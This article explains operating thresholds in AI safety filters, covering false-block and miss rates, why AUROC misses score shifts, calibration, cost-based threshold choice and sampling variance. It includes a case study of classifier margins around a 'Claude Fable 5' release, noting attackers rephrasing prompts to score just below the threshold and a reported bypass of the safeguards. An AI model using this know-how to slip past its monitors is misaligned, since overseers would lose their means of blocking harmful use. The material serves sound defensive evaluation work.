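# Instability of Operating Thresholds in Deployed AI Safety Filters

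## What is an operating threshold, and in what ways can it be unstable?

A safety filter is a program that checks the prompts people send to an AI system, or the system's answers, so that an operator can block the harmful ones. Some filters are small text classifiers. Others are guard models (language models that judge whether a text is safe) or activation probes (simple classifiers that read the internal state of the model they protect). Most filters output a score, and the operating threshold, written τ, is the score at or above which the filter blocks. The position of τ relative to the scores determines how many attacks get through and how many ordinary requests the filter refuses. The operator sets τ using limited data, then keeps relying on it while traffic, attacks and models change.

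### From a score to a decision

Consider a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 1,000 of them attacks. Suppose the filter gives one request a score of 0.62, which the service compares with the threshold τ. If τ is 0.5, the filter blocks the request, and if τ is 0.7, the request passes to the model. Many services also reroute requests. *Prompt injection detection*, Cloudflare's documentation for a commercial filter, describes rules that block a request, give the sender an extra challenge, or only log the event. (Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99 and low scores are suspicious, so its rules block requests that score below the cutoff.) *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard that decides on its own only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and hands everything else to a person or a stronger model.

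A filter on answers can apply its threshold many times to one answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes a guard that rescores the answer after every finished sentence and stops the model as soon as the score reaches the threshold τ. At τ = 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before the end and interrupted 28.5% of benign ones. Repeated checking probably contributes to these false alarms, since a benign answer has to score below τ after every sentence.

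### The error rates, on ten invented scores

Suppose a filter gives five benign requests the scores 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.44 and 0.52, and five attacks the scores 0.41, 0.46, 0.75, 0.82 and 0.88. With τ = 0.5 it blocks one benign request and three attacks. The false-block rate, the share of benign requests that the filter blocks, is then 20%; papers call it the false-positive rate. The detection rate, the share of attacks that the filter blocks, is 60%; papers call it the true-positive rate or recall. The miss rate is the other 40% of attacks. A false-block rate and a detection rate together make an operating point, and every placement of τ produces one:

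| τ | False-block rate | Detection rate | Miss rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 0.46 | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.75 |

F1 is a common single-number summary: twice the count of blocked attacks, divided by that same quantity plus the false blocks and the misses.

AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores above a random benign request. The ten scores make 25 attack-benign pairs, and the attack scores higher in 22 of them, so AUROC is 0.88. The calculation does not use τ. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the operating points for every possible τ. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) notes that two curves with different shapes can have the same area under them.

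A filter with a high AUROC can therefore be useless at the strict settings many operators want. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation of a guardrail for AI agents, lists results for six models on 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them containing a misaligned action. One model, gpt-4.1-nano, has an AUROC of 0.943 but a detection rate of zero at a 1% false-block rate. At 80% detection, its precision (the share of its flags that are correct) is 0.982, which implies about eight false flags among the 500 benign conversations, or 1.6%. Raising the allowed false-block rate from 1% to 1.6% therefore raises detection from zero to at least 80%. This could happen if most of the attacks and a few benign conversations share the same top score.

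### How operators choose τ

The simplest choice is to keep the number in the documentation, often 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models at 0.5, including its own, for the reasonable reason that operators often don't know the share of attacks, which they need to tune a threshold well. But its results also show that a default can fit badly. ShieldGemma 2B, a Google guard model, scores 90.9 out of 100 on a threshold-free measure of how well it ranks the answers in one dataset, yet its F1 at 0.5 is 26.2 out of 100. Most of the unsafe answers must have scored below the cutoff. In the ten invented scores, 0.5 is also a poor choice, because 0.46 catches one more attack with the same number of false blocks, and 0.75 catches as many attacks as 0.5 with no false blocks.

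Changing the threshold helps only when the model ranks positive cases above negative ones well. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) compares a fixed threshold of 0.5 with thresholds tuned on 1,000 examples per question. Positive cases often scored below 0.5 even though AUROC was high, a problem that tuning can correct. On a dataset of contract clauses, tuning did not improve results because 0.5 was already the best threshold on the tuning sample and the model was weak at separating void clauses from valid ones (AUROC 0.784).

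An operator who wants to limit the rate of false blocks can set the threshold τ using benign scores alone. The service above scores a calibration set of 1,000 benign prompts and sets τ so that 1% of the scores, the target rate, lie at or above it. Shire and Kim (2026) use this rule for activation probes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, setting τ to the smallest benign score that at most 1% of the calibration scores equal or exceed. With 1,000 prompts, τ is near the tenth-highest score. If the realised rate, the share of benign requests blocked in use, matched the target, the service would block about 9,990 of its 999,000 benign requests a day.

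The resulting threshold is meaningful only for the filter that produced the scores. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, applied the same 1% target to three released detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and got thresholds of 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, all far below 0.5. The rule also does not set the detection rate. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) states formally that controlling the false-positive rate does not by itself bound the miss rate or how far the threshold can move.

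Where labelled attacks are available, an operator can pick the τ with the best F1, which in the table is 0.41. But F1 depends on the mix of attacks and benign requests in the test set, so a τ chosen on a set that is half attacks may not suit traffic with one attack in a thousand. The operator can also assign a weight to each false block and each missed attack, then pick the τ with the lowest expected loss. Cloudflare's documentation describes a manual method in which the operator logs at a moderate cutoff, reads the prompts that triggered the rule, adjusts the cutoff, and only then switches the action to blocking.

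### Three kinds of instability

"Unstable" can mean that the number τ varies between samples. If the service had drawn a different 1,000 benign prompts, the tenth-highest score would have been different. Some of the clearest measurements of this variation come from medical screening. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) treated 44,503 real participants as a population, drew 1,000 simulated studies of each size from it, and picked the "optimal" cutoff in each. The best cutoff in the full population was 8, but it ranged from 2 to 21 across studies of 100 people and from 5 to 11 across studies of 1,000. Published cutoffs also vary. *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints* cites a review in which 27 studies of another depression questionnaire found 17 different optimal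 cutoffs, between 7 and 27. These cutoffs were chosen to maximise an accuracy index, so the ranges do not carry over directly to a threshold set at a quantile of benign scores.

Instability can also mean that the error rates at a fixed τ are uncertain. The operator has to estimate the miss rate from whatever labelled attacks are available. Biswas froze the threshold of Prompt-Guard-2, a Meta detector, at 0.004 and tested it on 60 harmful instructions hidden in documents. The detector missed 13, or 21.7%, with a 95% interval from 11.7% to 33.3%. If the service's 1,000 daily attacks were all of this type, that interval would correspond to between 117 and 333 missed attacks a day.

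The rates themselves can also change over time. Users raise new topics, attackers find new phrasings, and developers replace the model, so even a perfect measurement goes out of date. OpenAI warns in its moderation guide that custom policies built on its category scores may need recalibration, because the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model. More calibration data would reduce the sampling uncertainty in τ and in its error rates, but it would not account for changes that happen after the data is collected.

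These problems can occur separately. None of the ten invented scores lies between 0.52 and 0.75, so τ can move anywhere in that gap without changing a decision. Moving τ from 0.47 to 0.41, about a quarter of the gap's width, changes three of the ten decisions.

With real scores too, a threshold can move with little or no change in error rates. Lopes, Sampaio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modified Transudates*, tested a laboratory index for a viral disease of cats on 176 samples. When they resampled their data, the best cutoff ranged from 3.62 to 17.42 while the AUROC stayed stable, but cutoffs of 6.30 and 7.54 gave identical error rates. When the threshold of Na's streaming guard rose from 0.5 to 0.56, the share of harmful answers it interrupted fell only from 95.0% to 94.3%.

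A wide range for τ is therefore not alarming on its own, because what matters is how much the operating point varies. Even a narrow range can shift the operating point substantially if many scores fall within it. However, a range of scores that is empty in a sample of 176, or even 1,000, may not be empty in a day's traffic of a million requests, where 0.1% is 1,000 requests.

### Why AUROC does not register a shift

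Add 0.10 to each of the ten scores and leave τ at 0.5. The benign requests at 0.44 and 0.52 now score 0.54 and 0.62, and the attacks at 0.41 and 0.46 now score 0.51 and 0.56. The false-block rate goes from 20% to 40% and the detection rate from 60% to 100%. AUROC is still 0.88, because an attack that outscored a benign request before the addition still does. In general, adding a constant c to every score has the same effect on decisions as lowering τ by c:

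P(score + c ≥ τ) = P(score ≥ τ − c)

A comparison between two scores cancels the constant, and AUROC consists entirely of such comparisons.

Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, built this case with artificial scores. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, but accuracy at the fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, slightly above chance. Artificial data can show that this failure is possible but not how often it happens. Shire and Kim measured it on real models by replacing the language model beneath a frozen probe. In their largest case, the false-block rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. For the example service, a rise of that size would increase the number of benign requests blocked each day from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

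Compressing a model can have a similar effect. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) reports on a small model that screens commands for danger. After quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, its AUROC fell from 0.895 to 0.830, and the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from about 41% to 89%. The ranking got somewhat worse, so this is not a pure shift, but the rise in approvals of dangerous commands is much larger than the fall in AUROC would suggest.

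### Probability calibration is a separate matter

Engineers also use "calibrating" to mean making a filter's scores behave as probabilities. If a filter is calibrated in this sense, 90% of the requests it scores at 0.9 are attacks. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin.

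Guard models tend to be poorly calibrated. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found that several made most of their predictions with 90–100% confidence. Under jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Calibration still varies among newer guards, with average errors in a comparison by Lek and colleagues ranging from 8.8% for their own model to 25.8% for the worst. A low overall error can also hide a high error on attacks. In one test by Biswas, most requests were benign, so Prompt-Guard-2's error was 0.062 over all requests even though it was 0.907 on the attacks alone.

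A threshold set at a quantile of benign scores does not require calibrated probabilities. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident filter can still block exactly 1% of benign requests. But recalibrating the scores can change the filter's decisions if the threshold stays fixed. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). The order of requests and every decision at τ = 0.5 stay the same, but a filter with τ = 0.8 would now let that request through.

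A filter that is well calibrated on a benchmark becomes miscalibrated when the share of attacks changes. The guard of Lek and colleagues turns its score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. A probability of 0.9 then means that the text is nine times as likely under the "unsafe" label as under the "safe" one. In the example service, with 999 benign requests for every attack, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999 that the text is unsafe, a probability of about 0.9%.

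The two kinds of calibration are related. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) argues that a statistical guarantee on a threshold holds regardless of how good the probabilities are, but that overconfident scores push the cutoff towards the extreme of the scale, where sampling noise affects it more. *UniGuard* found that training for calibrated confidence helped a threshold tuned on development data stay more useful on unfamiliar kinds of input. Without that training, the guard decided far fewer cases on its own.

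### Filters that return only a verdict

Some filters have no τ for the operator to adjust. Many guard models answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues explain that a probability has to be computed from the model's internal scores for those words, rescaled to sum to one. An operator who runs the model can do this, but a customer who receives only the word is limited to a single operating point.

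Access to the scores may not help much if they are all extreme. Na found that a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict gave 99.8% of its scores as zero or one, and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false-block rate.

A filter that outputs only verdicts still has an implicit threshold, and that threshold can shift. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) studies language models that check reasoning for errors. The models raised fewer false alarms when their context included an earlier episode of checking and repair, but none of 15 comparisons showed a detectable improvement in telling sound reasoning from faulty reasoning. The test could have missed a small improvement. The leniency improved the balance of errors in that study, but the same shift in a safety filter could let more attacks through. An operator who sees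 only verdicts could detect the shift only by running labelled examples through the filter again.

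## How does moving the threshold trade false blocks against missed attacks?

Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but blocks more benign requests, and raising it does the opposite. The number of extra benign requests blocked for each extra attack stopped depends on how well the filter separates the two groups and on how rare attacks are. This number usually rises as the threshold falls.

### The running example at three thresholds

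At a false-block rate of 1%, the example service blocks 9,990 benign requests a day. If its filter also has a detection rate of 80%, it stops 800 of the 1,000 attacks and misses 200. Only 7.4% of the 10,790 requests it blocks are then attacks.

That percentage is low because attacks are rare. On a test set that is half attacks, the same filter with the same τ would block 80 attacks for every benign request, so 98.8% of its blocks would be correct. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in use.

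Working out other thresholds requires an assumption about how the scores spread out. Suppose benign scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow the same curve centred on 3.17. (These scores can go above 1, as log-odds can.) Setting τ at 2.33 then gives the 1% and 80% above, and the other thresholds give:

| τ | False-block rate | Detection rate | False blocks a day | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
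|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 53% | 999 | 531 | 469 | 34.7% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 80% | 9,990 | 800 | 200 | 7.4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 94% | 49,950 | 936 | 64 | 1.8% |

Lowering τ from 3.09 to 2.33 stops 269 more attacks and adds 8,991 false blocks, about 33 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it again to 1.64 stops another 136 attacks and adds 39,960 false blocks, about 294 for each. This ratio rises because the attacks still getting through look the most like ordinary requests. Real scores are distributed less smoothly than a bell curve, and detection of one family of attacks can jump when τ passes a score that many of its prompts share.

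### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

Whether 33 or 294 false blocks is too much to pay for one stopped attack depends on what each error costs. Let F be the cost of a false block and M the cost of a missed attack, in any common unit. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks and b the share that are benign. For a request with score s, blocking costs F if the request is benign, and letting it pass costs M if it is an attack. Blocking is cheaper on average when

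M × P(attack, given s) > F × P(benign, given s)

Let A(s) and B(s) be the densities of attack scores and benign scores at s, meaning how common that score is within each group. By Bayes' theorem, the two probabilities are proportional to a × A(s) and b × B(s). Substituting these and rearranging gives the rule:

A(s) / B(s) > (F × b) / (M × a)

If the ratio on the left rises with the score, as it does with the two bell curves, the rule is equivalent to a single threshold. If the ratio rises and falls, for example because a cluster of harmless requests gets very high scores, no single τ reproduces the rule exactly.

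In the example service, b/a is 999. If a missed attack is as bad as 100 false blocks, the right-hand side is 9.99, so the filter should block any request whose score is at least about ten times as common among attacks as among benign requests. With the bell curves, the threshold is then τ = 2.31, which gives a false-block rate of 1.04% and a detection rate of 80.4%. The usual 1% target is about right for an operator who would accept 100 false blocks to stop one attack.

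A threshold that blocks 1% of benign requests would be a bad choice for an operator who would accept only 10 false blocks to stop one attack. Counting each false block as one unit of harm, that operator would incur 9,990 units a day from false blocks and 2,000 from missed attacks. Without any filter, the 1,000 daily attacks would cause 10,000 units of harm, so the filter would do more harm than good. At this threshold, the filter breaks even when a missed attack is as harmful as about 12.5 false blocks. The best threshold for this operator is about 3.04, where the filter blocks 0.12% of benign requests and 55% of attacks.

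The rule can also be written as a probability cutoff, where the operator blocks a request if its chance of being an attack exceeds F/(F + M). When M is 100 times F, the cutoff is 1/101, so the operator should block even a request that is almost 99% likely to be harmless. This is consistent with the 7.4% above because that figure averages over all blocked requests, from those with about a 1% chance of being attacks to those that are almost certainly attacks. The cutoff works only if the filter's probabilities are calibrated for the real share of attacks.

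### How uncertain costs and attack shares move τ

An operator rarely knows F, M or a precisely. The attack share is hard to measure because missed attacks look like ordinary traffic, and the cost of a miss depends on what the attacker does next.

Attacks are rare enough here that the rule depends almost entirely on the product of the ratio M/F and the attack share. A tenfold error in either one moves τ by nearly the same amount, about 0.73 in the example. Suppose the operator is confident that a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks, but thinks the attack share could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. Across that range, the best threshold falls from 3.04 to 1.58, and the best false-block rate rises from 0.12% to 5.7%.

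The operator still has to pick one τ. Expected loss is linear in M, so an operator who wants to minimize it can use the average of M's plausible values, weighted by their probabilities. This gives rare disasters a lot of weight. If there is a 99% chance that a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks and a 1% chance that it is as bad as 10,000, the average is 199. Using 199 instead of 100 lowers the best τ from 2.31 to 2.09 and raises the false-block rate from about 1.0% to 1.8%. The operator can average the attack share in the same way, unless attacks become more common when they become more damaging. In that case, the operator has to average the product of the attack share and M.

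### When a deliberate margin makes sense

A safety margin is blocking beyond what the operator's best estimate calls for. It has to be justified by something the calculation leaves out. The harm from a miss, however large, does not justify a margin by itself, because the rule already includes that harm as M and a margin would count it twice.

Suppose the operator aims for the threshold τ that minimizes the daily loss from false blocks and misses, but sets it 0.7 too high or too low. If a miss counts as much as 100 false blocks, the minimum loss is about 30,000 units a day. It rises to about 45,000 if τ is too high and about 60,000 if τ is too low, so it is safer to set τ too high and block too little. If a miss counts as much as 10,000 false blocks, the minimum is about 300,000 units. It rises to about 596,000 if τ is too high but only to 450,000 if τ is too low, so it is safer to err towards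 blocking. The two mistakes are equally bad when a miss counts as much as about 999 false blocks, because that weight offsets the 999 benign requests for every attack.

The rule treats the spread of attack scores as fixed, but an attacker whose prompt is blocked can rephrase it until it scores slightly below τ. With a margin, an attacker who lowers the score slightly gains access only to requests that are probably harmless anyway.

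### Good rankers and low false-block rates

The trade also depends on the filter, and a filter with a higher AUROC can offer worse terms at the low false-block rates that operators want. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts, repeated the training on three random splits of the data, and tested the results on three unfamiliar datasets. In the hardest dataset, 339 attacks appear alongside 339 benign prompts that deliberately contain words typical of attacks. Two of the detectors compared there were TF-IDF, a simple model based on how distinctive each word is, and DeBERTa, a neural network that reads words in context:

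| Detector | AUROC | Detection at 1% false blocks | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.923 | 23% | 54% | 75% |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 35% | 60% | 64% |

TF-IDF ranks prompts better overall and catches more attacks at a 10% false-block rate. At 1% and 5%, DeBERTa catches more on average, but its detection rate has standard deviations of 19 and 37 points, respectively, across the three splits. A 1% limit on 339 benign prompts allows only three false blocks, so a few odd prompts can determine the result. The test on familiar data has only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% limit there allows no false blocks.

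A larger dataset, with 1,993 benign prompts, gives steadier figures and a smaller reversal. The neural network RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.840 and caught 10.0% of attacks at a 1% false-block rate. A version with added hand-written rules about prompt structure had a lower AUROC, 0.812, but caught 11.8%. On the same dataset, LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner, had the best AUROC of the three detectors compared and also caught the most attacks at false-block rates of 1% and 5%. On the hardest dataset, it caught none at 1%. AUROC is sometimes a good guide to how many attacks a detector catches at low false-block rates, but operators have to check this directly.

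Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor probability calibration explains most of the failures at strict thresholds, though they did not measure calibration. That explanation doesn't fit the measure they used, because detection at a fixed false-block rate depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that fails at a 1% false-block rate ranks some benign prompts above most attacks, and recalibrating its probabilities will not fix that. The figures also somewhat overstate every detector's performance, because the study took them from each test set's own curve, whereas an operator has to choose τ before seeing the traffic.

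### Claude Fable 5: a wide margin at launch

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it was unusually public about choosing to block too much. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to vetted partners because of its skill at cyberattacks. In the launch post, Anthropic described classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

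Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a cybersecurity filter with two stages. An activation probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the filter combines the outputs of both to decide whether to block. This design is appealing because attacks make up a larger share of the requests that reach the second stage. If the example filter were only a first stage, that share would be 7.4%, compared with 0.1% of all traffic. A second stage that blocked 95% of those attacks and 5% of the benign requests would leave about 500 false blocks and 760 stopped attacks a day, so 60% of blocks would be correct. These figures assume that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both flag the same harmless requests.

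On a software exploitation benchmark, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. This is strong evidence that they detect openly offensive tasks, but the benchmark does not measure whether they detect attackers who disguise what they are doing.

The 5% trigger rate counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-block rate. If nearly all sessions are benign, it implies that the safeguards wrongly interrupted no more than about 5% of them. But those interruptions can fall mostly on one group of users. If biology made up 2% of sessions and the classifier flagged every one, that would add only two percentage points to the overall rate, but biologists would hardly be able to use the model. The actual policy was close to this, since most biology and chemistry requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

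### Complaints and reasons

Programmers complained that the classifiers interfered with work unrelated to attacks. *False Positives*, an article on the news site it-daily, reports that in one case the system would look for unused code only by switching to Opus. Work in C, C++ and Rust seemed to suffer most, and words such as "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could trigger a fallback. Osmani, an engineer, lost access to Fable while building a statistics calculator for clinical-trial data. He called the intent understandable but said the zone of false positives around a flagged query was too wide.

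Criticism also came from inside Anthropic. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, praised the model but described its safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Most of the anger in Goldman's article was about a separate measure that weakened Fable's answers on frontier AI development without users' knowledge. Anthropic apologised and made that measure visible.

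In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Telling users about a block is fairer to them, but it also gives attackers feedback, which strengthens the case for a margin in the threshold.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's fullest account of the cybersecurity margin, came out three weeks after launch. It explains that the company deliberately set its classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably benign, and made this "safety margin" much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but accepted them so it could make the model's other abilities widely available. It also argued that many jailbreaks are narrow, so a user who gets past the classifier often reaches only material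 inside the margin.

The fallback to Opus strengthens this argument. A user who gets an answer from a weaker model loses less than one who gets a refusal, so F is smaller and the best threshold is lower. But F varies between users. The two models may be equally good for a simple question, while a researcher who chose Fable for a task beyond Opus loses nearly everything the new model offers.

Treating groups of users differently can also reduce the conflict. Anthropic observes in a later post that penetration testers and criminals make similar requests but differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Under the cost rule, the best threshold is higher for vetted users because they have a smaller attack share and a larger F. Anthropic's trusted-access programmes go further and lift some safeguards entirely for the users it admits.

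### The new classifier of 30 June

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models after learning of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check nationalities in real time. According to Anthropic, the reported technique gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The company still trained a new classifier, which it announced on 30 June, when the government lifted the controls. It restored access the next day.

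The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags benign requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only one technique, and Anthropic's post does not give a miss rate for attacks in general. It also gives no false-block rate before or after the change, so a programmer cannot tell whether the extra false blocks affect one request in a thousand or one in twenty.

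A deliberate margin also makes a false block harder to define. In its later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It expects to allow many low-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The false-block rate is lower if those blocks count as intended rather than as errors, though the user is blocked in both cases. Anyone publishing a false-block rate would need to include the definition of "benign" used to calculate it.

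### The biology update of August

At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) announced an update that, in the company's tests, cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. Users would see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to the weaker model, by then Opus 5.

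The post defends the original policy by arguing that misuse of biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. That comparison is reasonable for the many users who never ask about biology, but for biologists, a release that blocked their questions was not very different from a delayed one. The size of the possible harm also does not determine by itself whether to block, because it must be multiplied by the share of requests that are attacks. If one biology request in ten million came from someone building a weapon, a missed attack would have to be about ten million times as harmful as a false block to justify blocking a request that looked no more suspicious than average. Harm on the scale of a pandemic could plausibly meet that test, but the post estimates neither the harm nor the share of attacks.

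### Moving a boundary and retraining a classifier

An operator can cut false blocks by 85% by raising the threshold alone, or by also retraining the filter to separate attacks from legitimate traffic better. Suppose the example filter starts with a 5% false-block rate and misses 64 attacks a day. Raising τ from 1.64 to 2.43 lowers the false-block rate to 0.75%, but the filter then misses 231 attacks a day. If retraining moved the centre of the attack scores from 3.17 to 3.96, the operator could raise τ by the same amount and still miss only 64. False blocks fall equally in both cases, so you need the miss rate to tell which happened.

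In the August update, Anthropic moved the boundary so that more requests pass and retrained the classifier on new data. It also rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should catch, with detailed exceptions for benign uses. Rewriting the rules changes which requests count as errors, so comparing error rates before and after the update would require applying the same definitions to both versions.

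Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research content. The post gives no miss rate for either version and does not describe the test set. The 85% refers to fallbacks, which include both correct and false blocks. Most of the fallbacks that disappeared were probably false blocks, given how much the original classifier caught. An outsider can conclude that many more people get answers, but cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from accepting more risk.

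The 30 June change is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic trained a new classifier then too, yet false blocks rose. Retraining may have improved detection of one technique while making the filter worse at telling ordinary debugging from an attack, or the company may have chosen a more cautious threshold. Measuring both classifiers' detection and false-block rates on the same requests would distinguish these explanations.

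Anthropic adjusted the balance again in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the 85% reduction for medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. It also quoted Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. For Fable 5.1, a successor with stronger cyber skills, Anthropic again chose a wider margin. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. This fits the cost rule, because a more capable model makes each missed attack more harmful.

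The remaining blocks varied by subject. When the bioinformatics company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, the model nearly always refused tasks about pathogens, as Anthropic intended. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, but it did refuse some human genome analyses whose risk was less obvious, including analyses of how genetic variants affect a patient's response to a drug.

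## How far does a threshold depend on the sample used to set it?

The example service sets τ at the tenth-highest of its 1,000 benign scores. Lowering any of the other 990 scores would not change τ, so a 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them, the ones that look most like attacks.

An operator who knows nothing about the filter can still calculate how much the realised false-block rate varies between calibration samples. The calculation assumes that the calibration prompts are independent draws from the traffic the filter will screen, and that no two prompts have the same score.

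### The distribution of the realised rate

For each calibration prompt, U is the share of all benign traffic that scores at or above it. A random prompt has a 3% chance of scoring in the top 3% of traffic, and the same holds for every other percentage, so U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Higher scores have smaller values of U, so if τ is the r-th highest of n scores, the realised false-block rate is the r-th smallest of n independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

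For that number to land at u, r−1 of the random numbers must fall below u, one must fall at u, and the other n−r must fall above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the probability density

n! / ((r−1)! (n−r)!) × u^(r−1) × (1−u)^(n−r)

which is the Beta distribution with parameters r and n+1−r. Its mean is r/(n+1), and when r is small compared with n, its standard deviation is about √r/(n+1). Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, prove the result step by step for a test of whether a language model has memorised a text. They credit it to Vovk's work on conformal prediction, a family of methods for setting thresholds with guarantees.

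For the example service, n is 1,000 and r is 10. The realised rate averages 1.0%, and 95% of calibration sets give a rate between about 0.48% and 1.70%. With 999,000 benign requests a day, that range means roughly 4,800 to 17,000 false blocks, while the operator planned for 9,990. The rate exceeds 1% whenever fewer than ten of the 1,000 prompts come from the top 1% of traffic, which happens about 46% of the time.

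The mean across many possible calibration sets is on target, but the service draws only one set. If the draw is unlucky, the service blocks 17,000 benign requests every day until someone resets the threshold.

Smaller sets are common in research. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, describes a threshold set on 200 prompts with a 5% target, and notes that chance alone should cause some deviation from 5%. Since r is again 10, the Beta result gives a central 95% range of about 2.4% to 8.4% for the false-positive rate. The rate has a 45% chance of exceeding the target. In the example service, that range would mean 24,000 to 84,000 false blocks a day.

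The same calculation applies to any detector with a threshold chosen by rank. Yao and Juarez (2026), in *FARE*, use it for a detector that checks whether an image came from a certified generator, with 10,000 calibration images. The table puts their two strictest targets beside the cases above and adds a 1% target on 10,000 examples:

| Calibration examples | Target rate | Scores at or above τ | Central 95% range of the realised rate |
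|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.048% to 0.171% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.37% to 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.81% to 1.20% |

The first three rows have nearly the same relative uncertainty, from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the target. An operator who collects ten times as much data but also makes the target ten times stricter gains no relative precision, because the threshold still depends on only ten scores.

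### How many benign examples a target needs

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, turns this into a planning rule. At a fixed threshold, each benign example either triggers the filter or does not, so the measured rate has a 95% interval of about ±2√(p(1−p)/n) around a true rate p. When p is small, 1−p is close to 1 and the half-width is about 2√(p/n). Setting that equal to half of p and solving for n gives

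n ≈ 16/p

For a relative precision of ±h, the general rule is n ≈ 4/(h²p):

| Target rate | ±50% | ±25% | ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Every entry in the ±50% column corresponds to 16 expected scores above the threshold. The other two columns correspond to 64 and 400.

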